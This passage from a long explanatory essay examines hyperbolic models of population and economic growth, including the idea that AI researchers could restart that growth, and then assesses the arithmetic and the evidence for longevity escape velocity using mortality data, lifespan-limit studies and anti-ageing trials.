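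The doomsday formula has a similar problem in the year 1, for which it gives about 95 million people, while modern estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million. Its excellent fit depended partly on the estimates available in 1960, and the formula fits the revised estimates for early dates poorly.

This undermines the claim that two thousand years of data had established the exponent well enough to extrapolate. It doesn't refute the idea that more people produce more ideas. The separated land masses still support that idea, and a loop could have operated weakly or intermittently, with disease and war often cancelling its effects.

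### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to deal with the unevenness in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to gross world product (the total value of everything the world economy produces) from 10,000 BC to 2019. Like the doomsday equation, his model allows the growth rate to depend on the current level, by an amount estimated from the data. It also adds random shocks at every moment.

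The shocks have lasting effects. A fortunate century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster, so two histories that follow the same rule can diverge widely. The model therefore gives a range of possible paths instead of a single curve, and it can be used to measure how surprising a given century was. In Roodman's main estimate, nearly all paths eventually reach infinity, and the median date is 2047.

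Switching from population to output avoids the most obvious objection, since output kept growing when births fell. But the growth rate of world output has also fallen, from around 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in recent years, when under the model's rule it should have risen. Because each shock is independent of the last, the model can treat half a century of slower growth only as a run of bad luck, not as a sign that the link between output and growth has broken. There is little reason to accept the date if the demographic transition changed the process for good, though a version of the prediction might be plausible if something else could take the place of population growth.

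Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, not as a literal forecast. He thought the instability could run in either direction. When he let production use up natural resources in a related model, growth could end in collapse instead of explosion. His result is best read as conditional, much like the subtitle of the 1960 paper. It estimates how soon growth could become extreme if the forces of the last twelve thousand years still operate.

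### Could machines replace the missing births?

In the essay *1960*, Alexander (2019) dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to that year and suggests that AI could restart the loop. Economic output no longer turns into more people, but AI could turn money into researchers. Machine researchers would produce ideas, the ideas would raise output, and the output would pay for more machine researchers, without the twenty years it takes to raise a child. In the version on the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander calls parts of the argument very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher.

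This reply identifies the right link, which extrapolating a curve cannot do. Earlier machines also raised output, but they did not think of new ideas, so research was still limited by the number of people. If AI systems could do all of a researcher's work, that would change. If they could do only most of it, human researchers would still limit the speed of the loop, and their number depends on births, which are no longer increasing.

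The argument also assumes that ideas don't become too hard to find. In Kremer's simplest model they don't get harder to find at all, because a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. If the number of machine researchers rises in proportion to the level of technology, but each further 1% improvement takes more work than the last, growth speeds up only if doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% take less than twice as much work. Population history doesn't show whether this holds for AI, and the figures from Cunningham and colleagues give a reason for doubt, since they show steady progress requiring ever more research effort.

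The argument also assumes that people will keep choosing to invest. Machines can be copied only as fast as somebody builds chips and power stations, and the owners must keep deciding that more research is worth the money. For most of history, better harvests led to more surviving children without anyone planning it. Once parents could choose how many children to have, they spent much of their new wealth on other things. Companies have stronger reasons than parents to reinvest because they compete with each other, but they might also stop if the returns fell, or a government might stop them.

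## Longevity escape velocity: the argument and its arithmetic

Unlike population growth, longevity escape velocity (LEV) does not depend on a feedback loop that could break. The argument is older than its name, and early versions left out how fast medicine would have to advance.

### The first extension only has to arrive in time

The American novelist Robert Anton Wilson made most of the argument in *Next Stop, Immortality* (1978), published in the magazine *Future Life*. He started from the forecast that research would soon double the human lifespan to 140 years, which he considered conservative. Readers in their forties, whom insurers expected to die around 2008, would then live until about 2078. During those seventy extra years, scientists would probably triple or quadruple lifespans, and these readers would benefit again. People already alive could therefore live 400 or 1,000 years even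 if forecasts of such lifespans were several generations premature.

The argument requires only that the first extension come soon and last long enough for researchers to find the second, so nobody has to know yet how to stop ageing. Wilson thought the first extension was close, citing polls of scientists and experiments on rats and fish. In *Cryonics as Plan A* (2022), the life-extension advocate Max More recalls reading Wilson's article at fourteen and complains that the point of escape has been moving away for decades. *Learning From the Past*, a post on Fight Aging!, a website that supports life-extension research, says of Wilson's generation, "They were wrong, and they were too early." A late first extension doesn't refute the logic, but Wilson gave no threshold, so his readers couldn't check whether medicine was getting closer to it.

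### Repair, then better repair

More credits the term to David Gobel, another advocate of life extension. Aubrey de Grey, who first used "escape velocity" in print in 2002, added a particular kind of therapy and later a number. In *Time to talk SENS* (2002), he and several biologists described ageing in three stages. Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, produces toxins. The toxins cause damage, a little of which the body cannot remove, and this damage builds up and eventually causes disease and frailty. Preventing the damage would mean redesigning metabolism, which biologists don't understand well enough. De Grey proposed leaving metabolism alone and repairing the damage periodically. He named the plan SENS, for Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (senescence means ageing).

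The escape velocity argument also works better with repair than with prevention. A drug that only slowed the damage would do little for a 60-year-old who had already accumulated it, whereas repair could make that person biologically younger. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, lists seven kinds of damage: lost cells, harmful cells that fail to die, cancer-causing mutations, mutations in the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, waste inside cells, waste between cells, and chemical bonds that stiffen tissue. He proposed a remedy for each, such as stem cells to replace lost cells and enzymes from microbes to digest the waste inside cells.

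Suppose that such therapies remove about half of each kind of damage from someone with 25 years left to live. De Grey estimated that they would make this person 15 to 20 years younger biologically, and that ageing would then proceed at about half its former speed. After 30 years the person would have returned to their biological age before treatment. If medicine made no further progress, the person would die about 40 years later than without treatment.

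Each repeat of the same treatment would help less than the last. In his 2007 Edge essay, de Grey divides damage into "easy" types, which the first therapies can repair, and "difficult" types, which they can't. A 60-year-old has sixty years of each. Twenty years after treatment, the same person has twenty years of easy damage but eighty of difficult damage, so the old therapies might rejuvenate them by only ten years. The plan therefore fails unless researchers improve the therapies considerably in the two decades between treatments.

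De Grey expected them to, because he thought first breakthroughs are hard to predict but later refinements come steadily. People failed to fly for centuries, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic within 24 years, the first jet airliner followed 22 years later and Concorde 20 years after that. De Grey also thought humans had an advantage over mice. A mouse whose therapy added two years to its life would need a better one almost at once, while a person would not need one for twenty years.

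### What the simulation assumed

De Grey and the programmer Chris Phoenix turned this reasoning into a simulation in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (Phoenix and de Grey, 2007). They assumed that people decline mainly because side effects of their metabolism accumulate and interact. They first checked that their simulated people died at realistic ages, using populations in which few people die of causes unrelated to age. Then they simulated therapies, concentrating on repair. They concluded that once therapies pass a certain level of efficacy, a plausible rate of further improvement can extend healthy life indefinitely.

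In the Edge essay, de Grey put that rate at a halving of the damage that therapies cannot repair about every 40 years, and slower after that. A much cruder calculation than the simulation shows why the requirement might ease. Therapies that repair half of a 60-year-old's damage leave 30 years' worth. To keep the total at 30, they can leave a quarter unrepaired when the person is 120 and an eighth at 240. Researchers have 60 years for the first of these halvings and 120 for the next, because each extra year adds proportionally less damage to a longer life.

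This works only if the same kinds of damage keep accumulating at the same pace and no new kind becomes deadly later. The realistic ages at death are weak evidence for that, since quite different models produce them too, and a model that matches all the deaths on record can still be wrong about 200-year-olds. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) gets a realistic rise in death rates from a network of 10,000 nodes that gradually become damaged. *Foundations of Gerophysics* (2026), a conference report, describes a model by the biologist Uri Alon in which the body produces damage faster with age and reaches a limit on how fast it can remove that damage.

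### How fast death rates would have to fall

The threshold is easier to check in death rates than in damage, since governments record deaths. For most of adult life, the chance of dying within a year rises by a roughly constant percentage, b, with each year of age. This is the Gompertz law. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates b at 8.5% for American men between 40 and 100, while de Grey used about 10%. If b is 9%, the risk doubles every 7.7 years.

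Suppose that medical progress also lowers the death rate at every age by c per calendar year. The death rate at age x in year t is then:

death rate = A × e^(bx − ct)

A sets the overall level. Someone who is 50 at the start is 50 + t after t years, and putting that age into the formula gives the person's own risk:

own risk = (risk at the start) × e^((b − c)t)

A person's risk therefore grows at b − c. With c at 1.5%, it grows at 7.5% a year and doubles every 9.2 years instead of every 7.7. If c reaches 9%, the risk stops growing, and with a higher c it falls. Escape requires death rates at every age to keep halving about every 7.7 years. A single treatment that halved everyone's death rate would return each person's risk to its level 7.7 years earlier, and the risk would then climb as before. In a 2004 review of a book on the economics of longer lives, de Grey put the required fall in death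 rates at about 10% a year and complained that the book had discussed nothing faster than 2%.

This derivation assumes that c is the same at every age and that b stays fixed. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* (2026) gives some support for a fixed b, noting that the rise in mortality with age is fairly constant across human populations. But those populations had no therapies that repair ageing. *The new biology of ageing* (2010) explains that an intervention can lower the initial death rate, the rate at which mortality rises with age, or both. Cooling fruit flies, for instance, lengthens their lives entirely by making the rise less steep. A therapy that cut b to 4.5% in people would also halve the speed that medicine needed to reach.

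### Why "months per year" is not an approach

Popular accounts of LEV often start from the claim that science already adds part of a year to life expectancy every year. The science writer Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, puts the gain at a couple of months per year. The formula gives nearly the same figure. If death rates fall by c per year at every age, the age at which people reach any given level of risk rises by c/b years per calendar year. With c at 1.5% and b at 9%, that is a sixth of a year, or two months.

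Medicine gets closer to escape velocity only if the yearly gain grows. If c stayed at 1.5% for a century, medicine would give back two months every year and would still be at a sixth of escape velocity. More gives an example in which medicine delays his ageing by four months a year when he is 65, six at 70, nine at 75 and twelve at 80. In the formula, c would have to rise from 3% to 9% over those fifteen years. He points out that if the gain at 80 were only three months, he might live just a few years longer than people now expect.

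Life expectancy at birth can also rise quickly without adults living any longer. Imagine a country where 10% of babies die soon after birth and everyone else lives to 70 on average. Life expectancy at birth is 63. If doctors eliminated those infant deaths over seven years, and people who survived infancy still lived to 70 on average, life expectancy at birth would rise to 70, a gain of one year per year.

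As de Grey explains, statisticians calculate the usual life expectancy figure for imaginary people who face this year's death rates at each age throughout their lives. It therefore leaves out future progress and isn't a forecast for real babies. A better test of escape is to follow people born in the same year and see whether their death rate still rises as they get older.

### Escaping at the wrong age

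Keeping the risk of death from rising with age helps people less if their risk is already high. Rafal Smigrodzki, who worked on ways to replace damaged mitochondria, made this objection in 2005, in an exchange reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity*. Babies born after escape velocity is reached could keep a very low risk indefinitely, but people who were already fifty would keep a fifty-year-old's risk, and nearly all of them would eventually die from it.

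If the yearly risk of death stays constant, the average time left to live is 1 divided by that risk. The table applies this to the death rates that *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fitted for American men, using the same paper's value of 8.5% for b.

| Age now | Risk of dying per year | Average years left, no progress | Average years left, c = 1.5% | Average years left, c = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
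| 50 | 0.4% | 31 | 35 | 247 |
| 60 | 0.9% | 23 | 25 | 106 |
| 70 | 2.2% | 15 | 17 | 45 |
| 80 | 5.2% | 9.6 | 10.4 | 19 |

An 80-year-old at exactly escape velocity would gain about ten years. Even the 50-year-old's 247 years fall far short of the 1,000 or more that de Grey has in mind, which would require a yearly risk of death of 0.1% or less.

De Grey replied that Smigrodzki's analysis was correct but that he had never proposed stopping there. He expected people who only just reached escape velocity to return to the health and risk of young adults within a few decades. That requires much faster progress than escape velocity does. For a 50-year-old's risk to fall from 0.4% to 0.1% in thirty years, death rates at every age would have to halve about every five years. The steep effect of starting age also underlies de Grey's best-known claim, made in the 2004 paper, that the first person to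 live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

### Diminishing returns and hidden damage

In *Stop Making SENS*, Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student in evolutionary biology, objects that medicine has no equivalent of gravity weakening with height. He expects diminishing returns instead, as in most engineering. Astronauts landed on the Moon eight years after the race to reach it began, but thirty years later about half of all robots sent to Mars still failed to arrive intact. De Grey's history of flight arguably supports Weinstein too, since it ends with Concorde, which airlines retired in 2003 and have not replaced with another supersonic airliner.

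Diminishing returns don't rule out LEV by themselves, because progress has to be fast enough but doesn't have to accelerate. Measured in death rates, however, the required pace is very demanding. Death rates at every age would have to halve about every 7.7 years, which would bring them to about a thousandth of today's after 77 years. De Grey can answer that the same progress looks far more modest when measured as damage, because the required rate then falls over time. The disagreement is therefore about whether the remaining damage gets harder to repair faster than the required rate falls. The simulation can't settle this, because its users choose how quickly therapies improve.

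Weinstein also argues that natural selection tends to make the causes of ageing take effect at about the same age, because it acts most strongly against whatever harms people earliest and delays it until it coincides with the rest. Curing one cause would then add little to lifespan, because the others would soon do harm. De Grey largely agrees, and rejects single-cause therapies for a similar reason. His plan treats all seven kinds of damage together, so this objection is serious only if the list is incomplete.

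Weinstein describes two problems that are not on de Grey's list. He argues that a brain that evolved for a life of at most about 120 years will run out of room for memories, and that tissues gradually lose the information that tells new cells what to become. He offers little direct evidence that either problem would be fatal, but it is hard to answer his broader point that each increase in maximum lifespan should reveal problems nobody has yet lived long enough to have.

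De Grey concedes this as well. In the Edge essay he expects repair to unmask new aspects of ageing that would eventually be fatal, though not at ages people reach now. He left one candidate, mutations unrelated to cancer, off his list because he thought they would do no harm until people were several times older than anyone today. If so, they would not matter for the first extension but might matter for a life of 1,000 years. He answers that researchers will have decades to deal with each new problem. The oldest survivors would develop it first, which would provide some warning, but researchers could hardly begin to study it in people before then.

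### Waiting for the results

Slow ageing gives researchers twenty years between treatments, but it also slows their experiments. As More points out, nobody can quickly learn whether a treatment extends the maximum human lifespan, and people could pass escape velocity without knowing it for decades. If a trial has to follow its patients for ten years, half of de Grey's twenty-year interval will have passed before doctors know whether the second round of therapies works. According to More, a treatment with serious unexpected side effects could also provoke a reaction that delays the other treatments.

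About 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, so a trial could show quite early that a treatment halved their death rate. With 2,000 people in each group, about 100 untreated people and 50 treated people would die in the first year. Showing that a 50-year-old will gain thirty years takes much longer, and de Grey's argument depends on that gain.

De Grey looks to mice for the first proof. In 2004 he set the milestone of tripling the time that middle-aged mice have left, which for a typical two-year-old mouse means about two extra years. His 2025 talk *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* described a gain of about four months and plans for a trial of eight treatments in 2,000 mice.

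### Steele's case, and whether AI could win the race

Steele made the most recent popular case for LEV in a November 2026 article. He presents LEV as an extension of something that already happens. A child born in the 1950s might have avoided polio thanks to a new vaccine, taken statins for high cholesterol in the 2000s and so lived long enough to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s. Each treatment only had to arrive before the disease it was needed for, so nobody had to cure everything at once.

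Steele calculates that the average person in the world is about 30 and has more than 40 years left. He finds that the time left is similar in rich countries, where the average person is about 40 and life expectancy is just over 80. Medicine could change a great deal in that time. He mentions a gene editor that sharply lowers cholesterol, a personalised vaccine against melanoma, and a trial in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving lab-grown cells.

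These are real advances, but Steele's title claims far more than his reasoning supports. His example shows that a person can benefit from several treatments in turn, which is also true well below escape velocity. On current trends, he expects life expectancy to be only a few years higher by the time today's 30- and 40-year-olds approach it. The formula gives a similar result. If c stays at 1.5%, forty years of progress will cut death rates at each age by 45%, which adds between six and seven years to life expectancy. Someone who is 40 today will still see their risk of death rise about 20-fold by the age of 80, compared with 37-fold if progress stopped.

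To reach escape velocity from there, medicine would have to lower death rates six times as fast. Steele reports that the heads of two AI companies expect a speed-up on that scale. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind considers the end of disease possible within about a decade. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz applies the idea to LEV in FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*, suggesting that AI will help more people stay healthy until the next generation of therapies arrives.

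Amodei's figures amount to a tenfold speed-up. If death rates responded in proportion, c would rise from 1.5% to 15%, well above the threshold. Over ten years a person's own risk would fall by about 45%, instead of more than doubling without any progress. But if medical progress then returned to its old rate, the risk would be back at its starting level eight years later. A century of progress at the present rate offsets about 17 years of ageing, however quickly it arrives, so a single burst would not keep the risk down indefinitely.

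Death rates might also respond to AI more slowly than research does. AI could propose and test treatments in the laboratory much faster than people can, but doctors would still have to give them to patients and wait to see whether they live longer. AI could shorten that wait by finding early signs that predict a longer life. Researchers would first have to show that those signs predict survival, and for treatments unlike any in use today, they would again have to follow patients for years.

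## What life tables, animal studies and trials show about ageing

Government records of deaths by age cover enough years to show how far medicine is from halving death rates every 7.7 years, the pace that longevity escape velocity (LEV) requires. Experiments, unlike death records, can test whether treatments aimed at ageing itself lengthen life and whether a second treatment can build on the first.

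### A line of records

The most encouraging trend is the rise in the record for life expectancy, meaning the highest of any country in a given year. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that this record had risen by three months a year for 160 years. For women it rose from about 45 years in 1840 to almost 85 in 2000. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* shows the lead passing from Norway in the mid-1800s to the non-Maori population of New Zealand by 1880. The record repeatedly passed limits that experts had proposed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a limit of about 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already exceeded.

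The rise in life expectancy may be less steady than it looks. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reassessment from the French demographic institute INED, finds that the pace varied as the causes of progress changed. Life expectancy rose faster when doctors and governments were defeating infectious diseases than it did later, when most of the gains came from progress against heart disease and strokes. On this account, the trend consists of separate waves of progress, like staggered S-curves that together can resemble steady growth.

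Record life expectancy can also keep rising while gains slow in every population, because a new leader takes over when the old one falls behind. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. In the top tenth of regions, men's life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and still rose by 77 days a year in the 2010s. In the bottom tenth, the yearly gain fell from 129 days to 59. Bonnet and colleagues take the steady progress at the top as a sign that life expectancy has not reached its limit, but membership of the top tenth changed, and the regions that had led in the 1990s did slow down. The western part of inner London rose from 132nd place in male life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019, which may partly reflect who could afford to live there.

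### Evidence of a slowdown

S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that life expectancy is approaching a limit. In 2024, he and his colleagues published the best-known recent case for a slowdown, in *Nature Aging*. They studied eight of the longest-lived countries plus Hong Kong and the United States. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that their figures covered 1990 to 2019 and came from a database run by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. They counted a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year as radical life extension, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a website that supports longevity research. Between 2010 and 2019, life expectancy rose by less than 0.2 years per year in eight of the ten populations, according to the physician Peter Attia's summary of the study.

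Olshansky and colleagues also estimated how many children born in 2019 would reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives their figures as 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys in Hong Kong, and 3.1% and 1.3% in the United States. If radical life extension had already happened, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150. Even radical life extension, in which life expectancy rises by 0.3 years per year, is less than a third of the pace that LEV requires.

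A 2025 reply, *Human life expectancies are still rising*, objects that Olshansky and colleagues followed a fixed list of countries, whereas Oeppen and Vaupel made a claim about the record, the highest national life expectancy in each year. With two more decades of data, the record was still rising in a straight line for both sexes. Both findings can be true, and Western Europe's regions illustrate why.

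All these studies calculate life expectancy in the usual way, from a single year's death rates. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead followed people born in the same year in 23 rich countries. INED reports that life expectancy measured this way was 62 years for people born in 1900 and 80 for those born in 1938. In the leading countries, it rose over that period by an average of 0.46 years per birth year. If that rate had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

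Most people born after 1938 are still alive, so Andrade and colleagues had to forecast the rest of their death rates. All six of their forecasting methods gave smaller gains in life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000, at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year in the leading countries. None of these generations was forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. The methods tended to underestimate lifespans, but in the leading countries the errors were 13% to 79% as large as the shortfall they now predict. The slowdown is probably not just an artefact, although with the worst method, error could explain most of it. All the methods extend past trends, so they can't account for a new kind of medicine.

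### Why the early gains came from the young

More than half of the forecast slowdown has already happened, among children under five. Andrade and colleagues broke down the Swiss figures by age and found that lower death rates before the age of five added 0.24 years per birth year for people born between 1900 and 1938, but only 0.07 for those born later. That decline accounts for 54% of the slowdown, while ages 60 and over account for 5%.

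Saving a newborn's life adds about 80 years to it, while saving an 80-year-old's adds perhaps ten. In the mid-nineteenth century, about a fifth of European babies died young. Fewer than 1% do now, so preventing all of those deaths would add less than a year to life expectancy at birth. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007. Life expectancy at 65 rose by only about seven years.

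Curing a disease of old age adds little because the patient soon faces the others. Suppose that one disease causes a constant share s of deaths at every age. A cure multiplies the death rate by 1 − s, and since the death rate rises by a fraction b with each year of age, the cure sets a person's risk back by:

years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / b

With b at 9%, curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths, roughly cancer's share in rich countries, gives 3.2 years. Life expectancy rises by slightly less.

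Each successive cure adds more years than the last, because fewer other causes of death remain. Removing a second quarter of the original deaths adds another 4.5 years, and removing a third quarter adds 7.7 more. This gives some support to de Grey's plan to treat every kind of damage together. The calculation assumes that the remaining causes don't become deadlier at ages few people reach now, which his critics dispute.

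Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel used this kind of calculation in *In Search of Methuselah* (1990) to argue for a limit to life expectancy. They found that life expectancy would reach 85 only if death rates from age 50 fell by 60%. By the formula, such a fall adds about ten years, which was the gap between American life expectancy and 85 at the time. Since even cures for the major degenerative diseases would reduce deaths by 75%, they thought it highly unlikely that life expectancy would exceed 85. Japanese women's life expectancy passed 85 twelve years later, though very few populations have passed it for men and women combined.

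### How fast death rates are falling

LEV depends on how fast death rates fall each year at older ages. The table shows the average yearly fall in the chance of dying within each age range across the 450 regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied. LEV requires a fall of about 9% a year.

| Age range | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
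| 55–74 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 75–84 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

A death rate that falls 1.4% a year takes about 50 years to halve. To reach escape velocity, death rates would have to fall more than six times as fast at ages 75 to 84, and about thirteen times as fast for women aged 55 to 74. None of the rows shows a clear acceleration towards 9% a year.

Bonnet and colleagues trace much of the recent slowdown to ages 55 to 74, while Andrade and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown they found to small children. The two comparisons cover different periods. Child mortality fell sharply in the early twentieth century, but by the 1990s it was so low that later changes in life expectancy had to come mostly from older people.

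The slowdown between ages 55 and 74 is also weak evidence of a biological ceiling. Bonnet and colleagues link it to drinking, poor diet, inactivity and the late spread of smoking among women in western Germany. In northern Italy and Switzerland, death rates at these ages kept falling. Bonnet and colleagues also note that many experts in the 1960s thought gains in life expectancy were nearly over, just before the treatment and prevention of heart disease began to lengthen lives again.

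The evidence among the very old is less encouraging. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) reports that the average remaining lifespan of 100-year-olds worldwide rose from 1.1 years in 1950 to only about 1.5 in 2023. This implies that death rates past 100 fell by roughly half a percent a year. In Salon's *Age limit* (2024), Shripad Tuljapurkar, a population researcher at Stanford University, emphasises the progress at somewhat younger ages and describes survival in old age as an advancing front. At present death rates, though, the front advances by about two months a year, while each person ages by twelve months.

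### The dispute over a maximum lifespan

Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at the age of 122, and nobody is known to have lived longer. Super Age, a website about ageing, reports that the oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026.

Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the highest age at death had stopped rising in the 1990s and that people have a natural limit below 125. Newman and Easteal (*The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, 2017) attributed this result to changing sample sizes, rounding errors and a mistake in handling zeros. When they predicted the longest lifespans from how death rates rise with age, the limit increased over time. By contrast, *Limits to lifespan growth* (2023) fitted curves to life tables for women in Sweden and Japan and found ceilings of about 124 and 125 years, which barely moved between 2010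 and 2020.

Calment's record could stand for a long time even if human lifespan has no fixed limit. Some researchers think that the risk of death stops rising at about age 110, and *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* cites estimates that about half of the survivors then die each year. If so, a 110-year-old has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching 123 and a 1 in a million chance of reaching 130.

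Even this plateau may not exist. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, warn that many recorded ages above 105 are wrong. A 100-year-old woman recorded as 110 still has the death risk of a 100-year-old, so a few such errors can make the risk appear to level off. Evidence for a hard limit has similar weaknesses. *Human mortality at extreme age* notes that one study finding such a limit used about 285,000 Dutch deaths without checking the ages. Only 0.5% of those people had lived beyond 107.

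Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, accepts that the longest lives are not getting longer but blames medicine, arguing that centenarians die partly because doctors diagnose and treat them less thoroughly than younger patients and because nobody has yet given people drugs that slow ageing. Whether or not this is right, every estimate of the limit comes from people who never received therapies that repair ageing. The estimates describe what LEV would have to overcome but can't show whether such therapies would succeed.

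### A limit from random mutations

In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) asked how long people would live if medicine reversed every form of ageing except somatic mutations, which are random changes in the DNA of the body's cells. These mutations are especially hard to repair because each cell has different ones.

One model starts with people who don't age and always have the death risk of a 30-year-old in Switzerland. Half of them would still be alive after 1,759 years. The model then adds mutations that kill cells. A brain cell acquires about 24 mutations a year, and each has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing it, so about 0.24% of brain cells die every year. The typical brain in the model fails after 198 years, when nearly 40% of its cells have died. The heart lasts 212 years. The liver lasts more than 37,000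 years because its cells divide and replace the dead ones.

Combining these organs with the lungs and the background risk gives a median lifespan of 156 years, with a range of 146 to 194 depending on whether a person's organs tend to fail together. This is about twice today's median but far below 1,000 years. If the model is right, the mutations unrelated to cancer that de Grey left off his list would become deadly much sooner than he expected.

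The result depends heavily on the chance that a mutation kills a cell, which nobody can measure well. Efimov and colleagues tried the whole plausible range and found that lifespans varied by a factor of ten to a hundred. Their main estimate used values near the high end of that range, so most of the alternatives gave longer lives. However, they counted only dead cells, not those that survive but work badly. The "upper bound" in their title is therefore not strict.

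The model also excludes replacing lost cells, the obvious remedy and part of de Grey's plan from the beginning. Efimov and colleagues say that replacing brain cells may be the only way to live past 150. Dmitrii Kriukov, who led the research, calls the result "not a verdict of inevitability" in Starr's *Ultimate Limit of The Human Lifespan May Be Identified, Study Suggests* (2026). The ageing researcher João Pedro de Magalhães is more critical in BBC Science Focus' *We’ve found the true limit on how long humans can live* (2026). He calls any limit based on mutations alone highly speculative and suspects that ageing comes from how cells are programmed rather than from accumulated damage. If so, reprogramming cells might extend life much further.

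### Longer-lived mice

Animal experiments provide the clearest evidence that a treatment can slow ageing. The largest effects come from short-lived species. Silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, according to the 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record died a week before its fifth birthday, at roughly twice the usual age. But it was a dwarf born without working growth hormone receptors, a condition that nobody can give to an adult as a treatment.

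The best-tested drug is rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients rejecting transplanted kidneys. It inhibits mTOR, a protein that tells cells to grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that feeding it to mice from the age of 600 days, well into middle age, raised the age by which 90% of them had died by 14% (about five months) in females and 9% (about three months) in males. In 2014 Richard Miller and colleagues reported that a higher dose, given from nine months of age, raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males.

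Those percentages refer to the whole lifespan. Studies of very old animals often report the gain in remaining life, which can make a small effect look large. Carolina Macip and colleagues (2024) tested partial reprogramming, in which cells briefly switch on genes normally active in embryos, starting when mice were 124 weeks old. Untreated mice lived a median of 8.9 more weeks, and treated mice 18.5. Remaining life more than doubled, but total lifespan rose by only about 7%.

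### Trials in people

No trial has yet shown that a drug aimed at ageing makes people live longer. Trials usually measure outcomes that appear sooner, and improving those may not improve health. In 2014 Joan Mannick and colleagues found that six weeks of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved older volunteers' immune response to a flu vaccine by about 20%. Five years later, another drug that inhibits mTOR failed to prevent respiratory illness in a large trial of older people.

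The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave more than 100 people aged 50 to 85 a placebo or weekly rapamycin for 48 weeks. Its main measure was fat around the internal organs, which did not change significantly. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. A trial of this size and length could reveal common side effects but not a change in death rates.

Partial reprogramming was first used in a human patient in April 2026. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes how an ophthalmologist in Glendale, California, injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies. He had advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and could see only about half of what was in front of him. ER-100 uses parts of a virus to carry instructions for three proteins into nerve cells. The proteins switch on embryonic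 genes, which is meant to make the cells work like younger ones without turning them back into stem cells.

David Sinclair of Harvard Medical School, who helped invent ER-100, hopes it will be a first step towards reversing ageing throughout the body. He chose the eye partly because it is small and enclosed, so the treatment is less likely to harm other parts of the body. In the first phase, which may last up to five years and tests only safety, 12 patients will each receive one injection. If some of them see better, that would be early evidence that reprogramming can restore damaged human nerves, but a larger trial would need to confirm it. Better sight would not show that the patients were ageing more slowly or would live longer, since their hearts, kidneys and other organs are not treated.

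### Adding a second therapy to a first

De Grey's argument depends less on the size of the first gain than on whether later therapies can add to it. Randy Strong and colleagues (2022) gave mice rapamycin combined with acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch. Median lifespan rose by 34% in males and 28% in females. The gain in males was clearly larger than rapamycin alone had produced in earlier groups, while the gain in females was about the same.

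In a 2025 study by Lisonia Gkioni and colleagues, the cancer drug trametinib lengthened the lives of mice by 5% to 10%, rapamycin by 15% to 20%, and the two together by about 30%. The second drug kept roughly its full effect when added to the first. This counts against the idea that the remaining causes of ageing always cancel the benefit of treating another one.

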